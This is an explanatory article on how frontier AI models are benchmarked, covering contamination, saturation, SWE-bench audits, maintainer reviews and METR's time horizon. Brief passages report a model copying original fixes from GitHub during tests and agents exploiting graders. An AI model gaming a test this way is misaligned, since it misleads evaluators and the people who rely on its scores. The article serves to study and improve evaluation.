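# What capability tests of frontier AI models show about useful skill, and what they leave unknown about understanding

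## What a capability evaluation measures

A capability evaluation tests what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do, as opposed to what it tends to do. Most of these systems are large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text and code and then produce text, code or commands in response to requests. "Frontier" models are the most capable ones at a given date. Public comparisons between them rely largely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Early benchmarks resembled school exams, with one question and one answer at a time. Many newer ones test agents, which are models that work in many steps with tools such as a terminal or a browser.

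*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes the parts of a capability evaluation. A task is a single problem with defined inputs and success criteria, and each attempt at it is a trial. The scaffold is the software that gives the model tools and runs its steps. The grader, which determines success, may be a set of automatic tests, a human judge or another model. Many evaluations add a human baseline, the time or quality people achieve on the same tasks. The score is usually a pass rate, the share of tasks the grader marks as solved.

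### From prompt to recorded pass

In a hypothetical benchmark of 100 coding tasks, task 37 concerns a small program that handles bookings for a village hall. The prompt reads: "The program refuses a booking that starts at the moment another one ends. Fix this and leave everything else as it is." The scaffold copies the program's files into a sealed-off computer, passes the prompt to the model and carries out the commands the model writes.

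The model lists the files, searches for the word "overlap" and finds the faulty rule. The code treats two bookings as clashing if the new one starts *at or before* the old one's end and finishes *at or after* the old one's start. The model changes these comparisons to plain "before" and "after", runs the tests that came with the program, and reports that the job is finished.

The grader then runs 16 tests that the model never saw. Two of them fail on the original program. One books the hour after an existing booking, and the other books the hour before. The other 14 pass on the original program too, and check that the model's changes haven't broken anything, for instance that two bookings for the same hour still clash. The model's version passes all 16, so the grader records a pass for trial 1 of task 37. If the model had corrected only the first comparison, it would have fixed bookings for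 the hour after but not the hour before, and the grader would have recorded a fail. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that SWE-bench, a family of coding tests built from real software changes, uses the same two kinds of hidden tests.

If three programmers need 12, 15 and 20 minutes for the same repair, the median of 15 minutes can serve as the human baseline for that task. A model that passes 71 of 100 tasks has a pass rate of 71%.

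The results file doesn't record how the model reached its solution. The model may have worked out how adjoining intervals behave, recalled a published fix to a similar program, or changed symbols in the code until the visible tests passed. A transcript, the full record of a trial, sometimes shows which of these happened, and Anthropic advises developers not to trust a score until someone has read some transcripts.

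Every part of a test's set-up can change the score. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research results. A researcher then found that the grader marked "96.12" wrong where it expected "96.124991…", and that some task descriptions were ambiguous. With these problems fixed and a less restrictive scaffold, the same model scored 95%. Scores also depend on how testers treat refusals. Claude Fable 5 declined some test questions on safety grounds. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the model ranked at or near the top where an older model answered in its place, and markedly lower where testers counted refusals as failures.

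Evaluators also choose how to score repeated attempts. An agent that succeeds on 75% of its trials has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three independent attempts, and a 42% chance of succeeding in all three. A programmer who can discard bad attempts needs only one success, while a company whose agent issues refunds needs it to succeed every time.

Evaluators leave out human baselines more often than any other part of an evaluation, partly because of the cost. METR, a research group that times programmers on its test tasks, pays them at least $50 an hour. Lee (2026) calculates in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that one baseline for a 160-hour task would therefore cost $8,000 or more.

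### Contamination, saturation and construct validity

Contamination is the presence of test tasks or their answers in a model's training data. OpenAI compares it to giving students the problems and solutions before an exam. They may not memorise the answers, but they will do better than students who never saw them. For example, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The model completed the problem with its exact original wording in 54.6% of cases.

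To check whether models can guess how a problem ends, Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, tried the method on seven other models with recent competition problems, 30 of which appeared after all seven models. Given 60% of the text, the models produced no exact matches, which supports the original finding. Given 80%, they produced exact matches in 6.2% of cases even on those 30 problems, because competition problems often end in a stock request such as "Find m+n". The method can also miss contamination, so a lack of exact matches is only weak evidence that a model is uncontaminated. Two models built on Qwen2.5-Math bases showed almost no word-for-word recall, though they may have kept the benefit of the exposure.

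A test is saturated when scores are so near the top that it no longer separates models. The standard example is MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in subjects from history to genetics. GPT-3 scored 43.9% on it in 2020, and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. Since 2024, Lee notes, frontier models have all scored between 88% and 93%, and about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so scores have hardly any room to rise.

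*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a formula. It divides the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the standard error of that gap, which is the difference that chance alone would typically produce. If the result is *R*, the saturation index is exp(−*R*²), which is near 1 when the leading models are indistinguishable and near 0 when their scores are far apart. On a test of 10,000 questions, a best score of 92% and a fifth-best of 90% give an index of about 0.78. If the fifth-best score falls to 80%, the index drops to about 0.002.

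Of 60 benchmarks, 29 scored 0.7 or more on the saturation index. That count depends on how the formula treats test size. It uses the square root of the number of questions so that huge tests do not dominate. With the full number, only 18% of the benchmarks stay in the same one of the study's five bands, though their order from least to most saturated hardly changes. A high index can also occur when five models are stuck together at a low score, which Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation. Saturation may also be good news, because if a test is sound and every leading model is at the ceiling, the models can do the task.

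A test's soundness depends on its construct validity, the degree to which it measures the quality it is said to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks. Of these, 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, 32.4% compared models with a human baseline, and 16.0% used any statistical test or estimate of uncertainty when comparing scores.

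Their worked example is GSM8K, a collection of school-level arithmetic word problems. They judge it generally valid as a measure of school arithmetic. Its makers also proposed it as a test of informal reasoning, but a score is weaker evidence of that, because a wrong answer may come from misreading the question or from a multiplication error. Models also do significantly worse on newly written questions of the same kind, which is probably a sign of contamination.

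### Who relies on the results

Developers publish scores to advertise new models, but a high score can also be a reason to hold a model back. Under the version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* adopted in 2025, the company would not deploy a model that reached a "High" capability threshold until it had sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A model that reached a "Critical" threshold required safeguards during development, whether or not the company planned to release it. A test that marks correct work as wrong is a more serious problem in a safety decision than in a release note, because it can hide a dangerous ability. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* acknowledges that flawed tests can misrepresent the case for a model's safety.

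Governments both set rules for frontier AI and test models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) explains how the company's safety practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted guidance on running benchmarks, and its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* lists procurement specialists and business decision-makers among the users of the results. NIST has also begun a programme that tests models on data they cannot have seen before, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

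Forecasters extrapolate from METR's "time horizon", the length of task that an agent can finish. Lee reckons that if it keeps doubling every six or seven months, models will manage week-long tasks in 2027 and month-long ones in 2028. Epoch AI, another research group, combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which people also use to track trends.

### From a pass to a replaced job

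These readers want to know more than the test results show. The usual argument goes from "passed these tasks" to "has this skill", then to "does paid work" and finally to "replaces paid work". Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that good evidence for each step, gathered separately, may not add up to good evidence for the whole argument. The system, set of cases or measure of success at the end of one study may differ from the one at the start of the next.

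Inferring a skill from passes requires assuming that the tested tasks fairly represent the untested ones and that the skill produced the passes. The 71 passes in the invented benchmark fit the description "can fix bugs", but they fit "can fix bugs in small, tidy programs" equally well, and perhaps "can fix bugs whose repair is already public". These descriptions predict the same results on every task in the set but different results on the next job. Reynolds takes this point from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. In practice, a thousand more tasks from the same source would not show which description is right, but a few dozen large, untidy, unpublished programs might.

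Examiners constantly assume that a skill a person shows on a test will carry over to similar tasks, and it mostly does. A programmer who can repair the hall's booking code can still do it after someone renames the variables. *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) argues that AI testing has inherited such expectations from tests made for humans, while AI systems are markedly sensitive to small changes, including ones not meant to confuse them. A test can also fail to show an ability that a system has. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence, the possession of an ability, from performance, its successful display. Claude Opus 4.5's score of 42% on CORE-Bench understated its competence because of the test's set-up.

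Inferring from a model's skill on a test that it can do paid work assumes that the work resembles the test in its inputs, surroundings and standard of success. Even benchmarks designed around paid work resemble it only in part. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed three of them in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* and found that each relies on a single fixed prompt with no back-and-forth, and that none places the task within a company's wider policies and strategy.

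Reynolds gives a hypothetical legal example of failures that good test results can leave undetected. A model answers 90% of questions correctly when the test supplies the legal texts, and lawyers who review drafts from a research tool catch 99% of invented citations. But if the tool overlooks a controlling case in 20% of requests, and the lawyers do not search for missing cases, a fifth of the finished memos are defective even though both figures are accurate. In a similar real case, vendors advertised legal research tools as free of hallucination, meaning confident false statements, but a study by Magesh and colleagues, which Reynolds cites, then found hallucination on more than 17% of queries to two leading products.

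To conclude that a model could replace workers, one must also assume that the tasks make up the whole job, or that the remaining work costs less than the labour saved. The remaining work includes deciding what needs doing, agreeing it with a client and checking the result. Brand and Burnham expect that people would still plan, delegate and verify even if models scored very high on the three benchmarks.

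Checking is harder to budget for than it seems, because reviewers' success can depend on which system did the work. Reynolds makes this argument in terms of conditional probabilities. Suppose a weak and a strong system each produce 100 drafts. The weak system produces 20 defective drafts, mostly with glaring errors, and reviewers catch 19. The strong system produces 10, mostly with errors that read smoothly, and reviewers catch 5. Reviewers catch 24 of the 30 defective drafts overall, or 80%. Anyone who applies that average to the strong system will expect 2 of its defective drafts to reach the client, but 5 will, compared with 1 from the weak system.

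An employer can avoid much of the chain of inference by sampling the firm's own work and measuring the quality of the final output. The results support a decision about that firm and procedure, but do not establish general skill.

### Three questions inside "understanding"

People who doubt an impressive score often object that the model does not really understand. The word "understand" covers three questions, each of which needs different evidence.

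Whether a model grasps a concept depends on how it behaves across cases. A model that grasps how adjoining intervals work should handle them correctly in the hall's diary, in hotel nights and in a plain-language explanation, without contradicting itself. A pass on task 37 covers only one such case.

The mechanism is the internal computation that turns the prompt into the repair. People can know a system's mechanism whether or not the system grasps the concept involved. Engineers know every step by which a pocket calculator divides, but nobody concludes from this that the calculator grasps division. A teacher can also be confident that a pupil grasps division while knowing nothing about the pupil's neurons. The mechanism is still relevant to interpreting a score. Bean and colleagues hold that for many of the qualities benchmarks aim to measure, the process behind an answer matters as much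 as its correctness.

Whether people can follow the output depends on the reader as well as the model. The repair to the hall's program deletes two equals signs, and a programmer can quickly see why it is right. A correct repair that runs to 4,000 lines may be too hard for anyone on the team to follow, even if the model applied every concept properly and researchers could trace its computation. This matters more as people delegate more, since Brand and Burnham expect workers to spend a larger share of their time checking what AI systems produce.

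## SWE-bench: coding tests built from real software changes

SWE-bench tests whether a model can repair or extend existing software. Its tasks come from GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. Each project's repository holds its code and the history of every change. Users report bugs or ask for features in posts called issues, and programmers propose changes in pull requests. The project's maintainers decide whether to merge each pull request into the code.

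### How a past change becomes a task

To build SWE-bench, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) started with about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept merged pull requests that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the new tests on the code before and after each change and kept only the pull requests that made at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks.

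One of these tasks comes from Django, a toolkit for building websites. The issue reports that Django accepts usernames that end in a newline character. The model receives the issue text and the whole repository from before the repair, but not the pull request or its tests. It returns a patch, which is a list of lines to remove and add. The original repair changed `$` to `\Z` at the end of two username patterns, because in Python `$` can match just before a final newline, while `\Z` matches only at the very end of the text.

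The grader applies the model's patch to the old code and runs the same two kinds of hidden tests as in the village-hall example. In this task, the fail-to-pass tests try a username with a newline at the end. A typical task also has about 50 regression tests, which check existing behaviour. If any test in either set fails, the patch gets no credit.

The average issue is 195 words long. The average repository has 438,000 lines of code, and the original repair changes about 33 of them, so much of the difficulty is in finding where to make the change. Claude 2, the best model in 2023, solved 1.96% of the tasks. It saw only the files that a search program had selected and was not working as an agent.

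### Verified, and the audit of its hardest tasks

Because of how these tasks are made, a model can write a working repair and still fail. The programmer who wrote the tests usually knew the repair already, and the person who wrote the issue could answer questions about it, but the model has only the text.

OpenAI tried to remove such cases. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and in August 2024 the company released 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* connects this work to the company's Preparedness Framework. Verified became the standard coding benchmark in model announcements, and Epoch AI at one point estimated that only 5% to 10% of its tasks were flawed.

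By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks, so it audited 138 tasks that its earlier model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported. OpenAI found material flaws in 82 of the tasks (59.4%) and published the results on 23 February 2026.

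In 49 tasks the tests were too narrow because they enforced a detail of the original repair. One task requires pylint, a code-checking tool, to read type hints when it draws diagrams. The hidden tests import a function named `get_annotation`, but that name doesn't appear in the issue. If a patch uses a different name, the tests fail at the import, before they can check what the patch does. In another 26 tasks the tests were too wide. One task describes a single issue in sympy, a mathematics library, but its tests cover all three issues that the original pull request fixed. The other seven tasks had assorted faults.

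The 59.4% figure applies only to the hard tasks, which OpenAI chose because models failed them. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of Verified, which is already well above Epoch AI's estimate, and the true share could be higher because nobody audited the other 362 tasks. A model that solved every task except those 82 would score 83.6%, so the leading models seemed to have little room left to improve.

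In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, compared with 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, according to a forum discussion of the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*. Mythos Preview therefore failed only about 30 tasks, so it must have passed at least about 50 of the 82 flawed ones.

A model can pass a test that requires an unmentioned name if it has memorized that name, and OpenAI found direct evidence of this. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning referred to Django having added such a parameter around version 4.1.

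OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns, varying its approach as it went. Each model reproduced the original repair or the exact wording of the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash wrote out the Django username repair, a change from `$` to `\Z`, with the correct line numbers when given only the task's ID.

These examples establish that all three models had been trained on some of the answers, but not how many points each model gained from memorisation. A capable programmer could work out the username repair in minutes without having seen it. Anthropic removed every task that any of the compared models appeared to have memorised, and argued that memorisation did not explain Mythos Preview's improvement. OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

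### SWE-bench Pro and the second audit

The data company Scale AI built Pro to be harder and cleaner. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories: 731 public ones, 858 private ones, and 276 from code that Scale bought from startups and also keeps private. The original fixes average 107 lines across four files, while 161 of Verified's 500 tasks need a change of only one or two lines. To limit contamination, Scale took the public tasks from projects with "copyleft" licences, whose sharing conditions should discourage companies from training on the code. To limit unfair failures, people added a list of requirements to each issue and, where needed, the names that the tests expect.

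GPT-5 solved 41.8% of the public tasks but 15.7% of the startup tasks. Deng and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of commercial code. GPT-5 could also have scored lower on the startup tasks because it saw less private code in training.

The day after OpenAI recommended Pro, the forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* presented an audit of 100 random tasks, done with Claude's help. Its most common complaint about the tests was that they were too lenient. One task requires letting people register on a forum without an email address, but both of its tests supply one. In another task, a correct patch fails because the tests came from a version of the code in which "is not one of" wrongly behaved like "is one of".

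Pro still came into wider use, and the Center for AI Safety moved its public dashboard from Verified to Pro, as its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported a record 55.6% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025. By the second audit, top scores on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The initial 23.3% may partly reflect the test set-up, since Deng and colleagues report 43.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from autumn 2025.

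OpenAI published that audit on 8 July 2026, according to Hyrax's *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026). An automatic filter first flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then examined each flagged task inside its repository, running tests and reading failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task. The agents and researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI summarises this as about 30% and sorts the flaws into four kinds.

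| Flaw | What is wrong | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests enforce details that the prompt leaves open | Correct work fails |
| Underspecified prompt | The prompt omits a requirement that nobody could reasonably infer | Correct work fails |
| Low-coverage tests | The tests check too little of the requested feature | Incomplete work passes |
| Misleading prompt | The prompt points to the wrong behaviour or contradicts the tests | Work that follows the prompt fails |

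The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task that asks for one space while the hidden test expects two, so a solution that follows the description fails. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro less than five months after making it and did not name a successor.

### How a model passes a broken task

A score of 80.3% on 731 tasks means 587 passes and 144 failures. If 30% of the tasks are broken, or about 219, the model must have passed at least 75 broken tasks, even if all 144 failures were on broken ones. That minimum falls to 56 with the lower count of 200 broken tasks and rises to 105 with the engineers' count of 249. The real number is probably larger, because a model is unlikely to have solved every sound task.

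Low-coverage tests are an innocent explanation for some of these passes, because a model can pass them whether it does all of the job or only part. But the agents' review found only 30 tasks with such tests, and the engineers found 69. Subtracting these from each review's total leaves at least 26 passes by the agents' count and 36 by the engineers' on tasks whose flaws should have made the model fail.

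Good guessing can explain more of the passes on strict tests. Such a test rejects only patches that make a different choice from the original programmer's, and the surrounding code often suggests what that choice was. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) describes four Verified tasks whose tests require something the issue doesn't specify, such as an exact error message. Nearly all the leading agents passed them.

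Less innocently, the model may remember the repair from training or look it up during the test. Some of Pro's tasks originally included the project's later history, which contained the repair. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that one frontier model copied the original solution word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked GitHub, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. Looking up the answer is cheating, but a model can reproduce a remembered repair without intending to cheat.

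### Both benchmarks after the audits

Dan and colleagues, from Scale AI and Reflection AI, released a rebuilt version of SWE-bench Pro's public tasks in October 2026. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours checking flagged tasks. The team repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, leaving 642 in the set. When the engineers rewrote a task's instructions, a colleague who had not seen the original task or its solution had to solve the task from the new text.

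One repaired task concerns a program that lists the applications on a Mac. The instructions led models to report "Sample.app" where the test expected "Sample", and no model had ever passed. After the engineers changed the instructions to say that the ".app" ending should be removed, all five systems they tried passed.

The team changed or removed 66% of the tasks. This is compatible with OpenAI's estimate of 30%, because for 223 tasks the only individual change was to the grading files, for instance to stop the grader from running a whole project's tests when it needed only a few.

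On the new version, Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the tasks, all but four. The test allows no network access except to the model itself, and the grader applies the model's patch to a fresh copy of the repository, so the model can't easily pass by copying a repair or tampering with the test environment. Claude Haiku 5.5, the weakest of the 11 systems tested, solves 87.2%. These results suggest that most of the leading models' remaining failures on the old version were caused by the test rather than the models. Dan and colleagues acknowledge that memory may still help, since the original repairs are public and older than the models.

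Aggarwal and Hu estimated how far strict tests distort the ranking on Verified. They asked two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, to read each issue and its tests, and flagged a task when both models judged that some reasonable, correct patch would fail. On tasks with known answers, this method caught 89% of the overly strict ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. It flagged 117 of Verified's 500 tasks and 258 of the 731 in the original Pro. One flagged task is to stop a Django date field from crashing when someone enters an enormous year. Its tests require the field to return exactly "0-0-0", a value that doesn't appear in the issue.

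Claude then loosened the flagged tests, and Aggarwal and Hu re-graded 2,186 patches that had failed them, all from the 30 best submissions to Verified. This time, 61% passed. Because loosening any test lets more patches through, they also had tests loosened that neither model had flagged, for comparison, and 29% of the patches that had failed those tests now passed. If every newly passing patch on the flagged tasks were correct, 28 of the 30 submissions would change rank, by up to ten places. This is an upper bound, since some of those patches are surely wrong. Some of Verified's tests are also too weak. Aggarwal and Hu cite a study called *SWE-ABS*, in which stronger tests rejected about 20% of the patches that Verified had accepted from its top 30 submissions.

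### What maintainers would accept

Even perfect tests check only what the code does. Maintainers also care whether it is readable, comes with its own documentation and tests, and follows the project's conventions.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared whether AI-written code passed tests with whether it was fit to merge, using 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks came from METR's trial of how AI affects developers' speed, in which maintainers took an average of 1.3 hours per task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the projects' own tests in 38% of its attempts, plus or minus 19 percentage points. METR then reviewed 15 of the model's pull requests by hand and judged that none was fit to merge as it stood.

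Four of those 15 had passed the tests. Only one of the four had a fault in its core function, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. The researchers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to get a passing pull request ready to merge, about a third of the time the whole job takes. By that estimate, the model had still done a good part of the work. But the sample is tiny, the two projects have unusually high standards, and the reviewers were not the projects' maintainers.

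For a larger study, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR recruited four maintainers from three of the projects in Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 tasks without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. The patches came from five models, the oldest from mid-2024 and the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from autumn 2025.

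The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore treats 68% as a perfect score, so a model whose patches the maintainers accept on 34% of the tasks gets an adjusted score of 50%. On this scale, the maintainers' scores averaged 24 points below the automatic scores. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass automatic grading, even after allowing for the maintainers' inconsistency. The maintainers rejected some patches for their style, and others for breaking other code or not solving the problem.

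The study compares the models' single attempts with finished human pull requests, which programmers normally revise after comments. METR does not consider the gap a fundamental limit and expects better instructions to close much of it. However, METR also asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favored the models.

METR may have been too harsh in another respect, because it assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the automatic tests. Its own check found a wrongly rejected patch on only one of 27 tasks, but Aggarwal and Hu's results suggest that the tests wrongly reject patches more often across Verified as a whole. If so, the true gap is somewhat smaller.

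### What the scores still show

A flawed benchmark can still separate models that are far apart. If the model that scored 80.3% on Pro passed all 219 broken tasks, it also passed 368 of the 512 sound ones, or 72%. If the earlier model, which scored 23.3% (170 passes), passed none of the broken tasks, it passed 33% of the sound ones. Even under these assumptions, which make the gap as small as possible, the pass rate on sound tasks more than doubled in eight months.

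Memory, copying or a better scaffold could explain part of this rise. But copying can't explain much of the 99.4% on the rebuilt version, and the maintainers' verdicts also suggest that the models improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did much better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet by their standard too, and the step from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly an improvement in code quality, which the automatic tests don't measure. METR found weak evidence that the maintainers' scores rose about 10 points a year more slowly than the automatic ones, but this result depends on which models are in the sample. METR advises forecasters to treat benchmarks as one piece of evidence among several.

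Close rankings are less reliable. On the rebuilt Pro, Claude Opus 5 leads Claude Fable 5.1 by two tasks out of 642. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, replaced Pro in its coding index with a test called DeepSWE because some models had copied answers from project histories. The Decoder reports that this change raised GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex scaffold from 65 to 76 points, moving it ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's Claude Code, which scored 73.

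The leading laboratories have largely switched from SWE-bench to other coding tests. Neither OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* nor Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a SWE-bench score. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, up from 32.4% for Claude Fable 5.1, and 69.9% on FrontierSWE v2, up from 56.3%. OpenAI's tests include Terminal-Bench, in which an agent completes tasks by typing commands, and a private set of database migrations.

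| Coding test, as reported by OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 37.3% | 57.9% | 19.1% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 72.7% | 74.1% | 73.8% |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 47.5% | 53.3% | 43.6% |
| Internal database migrations | 42.7% | 63.9% | not reported |

For FrontierCode, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra an extra instruction to follow each project's conventions and write clean, mergeable code. METR thought this sort of guidance might satisfy more maintainers. How models compare also depends greatly on the test. Gemini 3.8 Flash is level with GPT-6 Astra on DeepSWE but solves a third as many tasks on Terminal-Bench.

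Some developers still use the older tests. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a model report from August, includes Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual, which has 300 tasks in nine programming languages. The report's evaluators changed Pro's official setup so that agents couldn't read the answers in the project history. Newer tests need repairs as well. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes an audit of Terminal-Bench 2.0 that found hidden requirements and overly strict tests. The benchmark's maintainers released the corrected tasks as version 2.1.

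## METR's time horizon: how long a task an agent can finish

METR's time horizon expresses an agent's ability as a length of human working time, whereas a pass rate only has meaning relative to its own test and can't go above 100%. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the agent should succeed with a stated probability. METR expects an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours to succeed in about half of its attempts at two-hour tasks.

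METR introduced the measure in March 2025 and plots each model's horizon against its release date. The chart has strongly influenced expectations of AI. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes a forecasting group that considers it the best benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI. Witkin himself thinks it provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers.

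### Timing people, running agents and fitting a curve

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained and has an automatic grader. The original set, Time Horizon 1.0, has 170 tasks from three collections. By Witkin's count, 66 are single steps from SWAA that take people one to 30 seconds. Another 97 come from HCAST and take about a minute to 30 hours. The remaining seven are machine-learning research problems from RE-Bench that take at least eight hours.

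For most tasks, METR hires people and times their work. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, and they generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. If three people finish in one, two and four hours, METR multiplies the times to get eight and takes the cube root, which gives two hours. The ordinary average would be two hours and 20 minutes, because a slow attempt raises it more. When METR has no reliable human times, it uses experts' estimates or the times of the people who checked the task.

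The agent then makes six independent attempts at each task, within limits on time and on the amount of text it can process. METR chooses the scaffold beforehand using a separate, smaller set of tasks, to avoid tuning the software to the test. Afterwards, people and models search the transcripts for runs in which the agent exploited the grader, and reviewers decide whether to change the score. The process involves about 1,000 runs and usually takes at least one or two weeks.

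Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here P is the probability that the agent succeeds, t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Fitting the curve means finding the values of h and b that best match the agent's passes and failures. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and P is one half. Because the curve uses logarithms, each doubling of t multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by the same factor, exp(−b).

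The curve therefore assumes that going from three minutes to 30 adds as much difficulty as going from 30 minutes to five hours, since both are tenfold increases. William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Fithian estimated each task's difficulty for AI from which systems had solved it, and fitted a flexible curve relating difficulty to human time. Difficulty hardly changed across tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes, and rose fairly steadily outside that range. So a model whose horizon goes from three minutes to 30 has made much less progress than one whose horizon goes from 30 minutes to five hours, although METR's chart shows the two gains as equal. Fithian's version was also more accurate at predicting results it hadn't been fitted to.

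### The 80% horizon and a constant failure rate

Few employers would hand over work that fails half the time, so METR also reports an 80% horizon, which it reads off the same curve. If P is 0.8, then exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)) must be 0.25, which means that b(log₂ h − log₂ t) = ln 4. Solving for t gives:

80% horizon = h × 2^(−ln 4 / b)

METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has a time horizon of about 12 hours at 50% success and about 70 minutes at 80%. The first is 10.3 times the second, or 3.36 doublings, so b is 1.386 divided by 3.36, or about 0.41. Each doubling of task length therefore cuts the model's odds of success by about a third.

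The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed a simpler model, in which an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, with the task's length measured by how long a human would take. The chance of success then decays exponentially with task length t, and the 50% horizon h is its half-life: P = 2^(−t/h). Setting P to 0.8 gives t = h × log₂ 1.25, or about 0.32h. Under this model, an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours should have an 80% horizon of three hours and 52 minutes, more than three times METR's figure.

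The two curves cross at 12 hours and differ everywhere else.

| Human time for the task | Success on the fitted logistic curve | Success with a constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 93% | 99% |
| 1 hour | 81% | 94% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 79% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 40 hours | 33% | 10% |

Claude Opus 4.6 fails more often on short tasks than Ord's constant-failure-rate model predicts from its 12-hour horizon. The same was true of its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports horizons for Opus 4.5 of four hours and 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. Ord's model would predict 93 minutes at 80%.

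The most likely reason is that length is only one thing that makes a task hard for an agent. Suppose an agent can never do 16% of tasks, whatever their length, because they need some ability it lacks, and has a constant failure rate on the rest. Its 80% horizon would then be about a tenth of its 50% horizon, as it is for both Claude models. The 16% is only an illustration, but METR's results for GPT-5 show similar unevenness. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Faulty tasks would have the same effect as missing abilities, because even a skilled agent can't pass a task whose grader is broken.

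Fithian's result may also explain part of the gap. If three-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard, a single slope fitted to all the data will be too shallow in some places, and the 80% point becomes hard to locate. Claude Opus 4.5's 27 minutes falls within that range, where a small change in success rate could change the figure a lot. Random error in the 50% horizon is a weaker explanation. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 starts at five hours, and even that would give an 80% horizon of 97 minutes under Ord's model.

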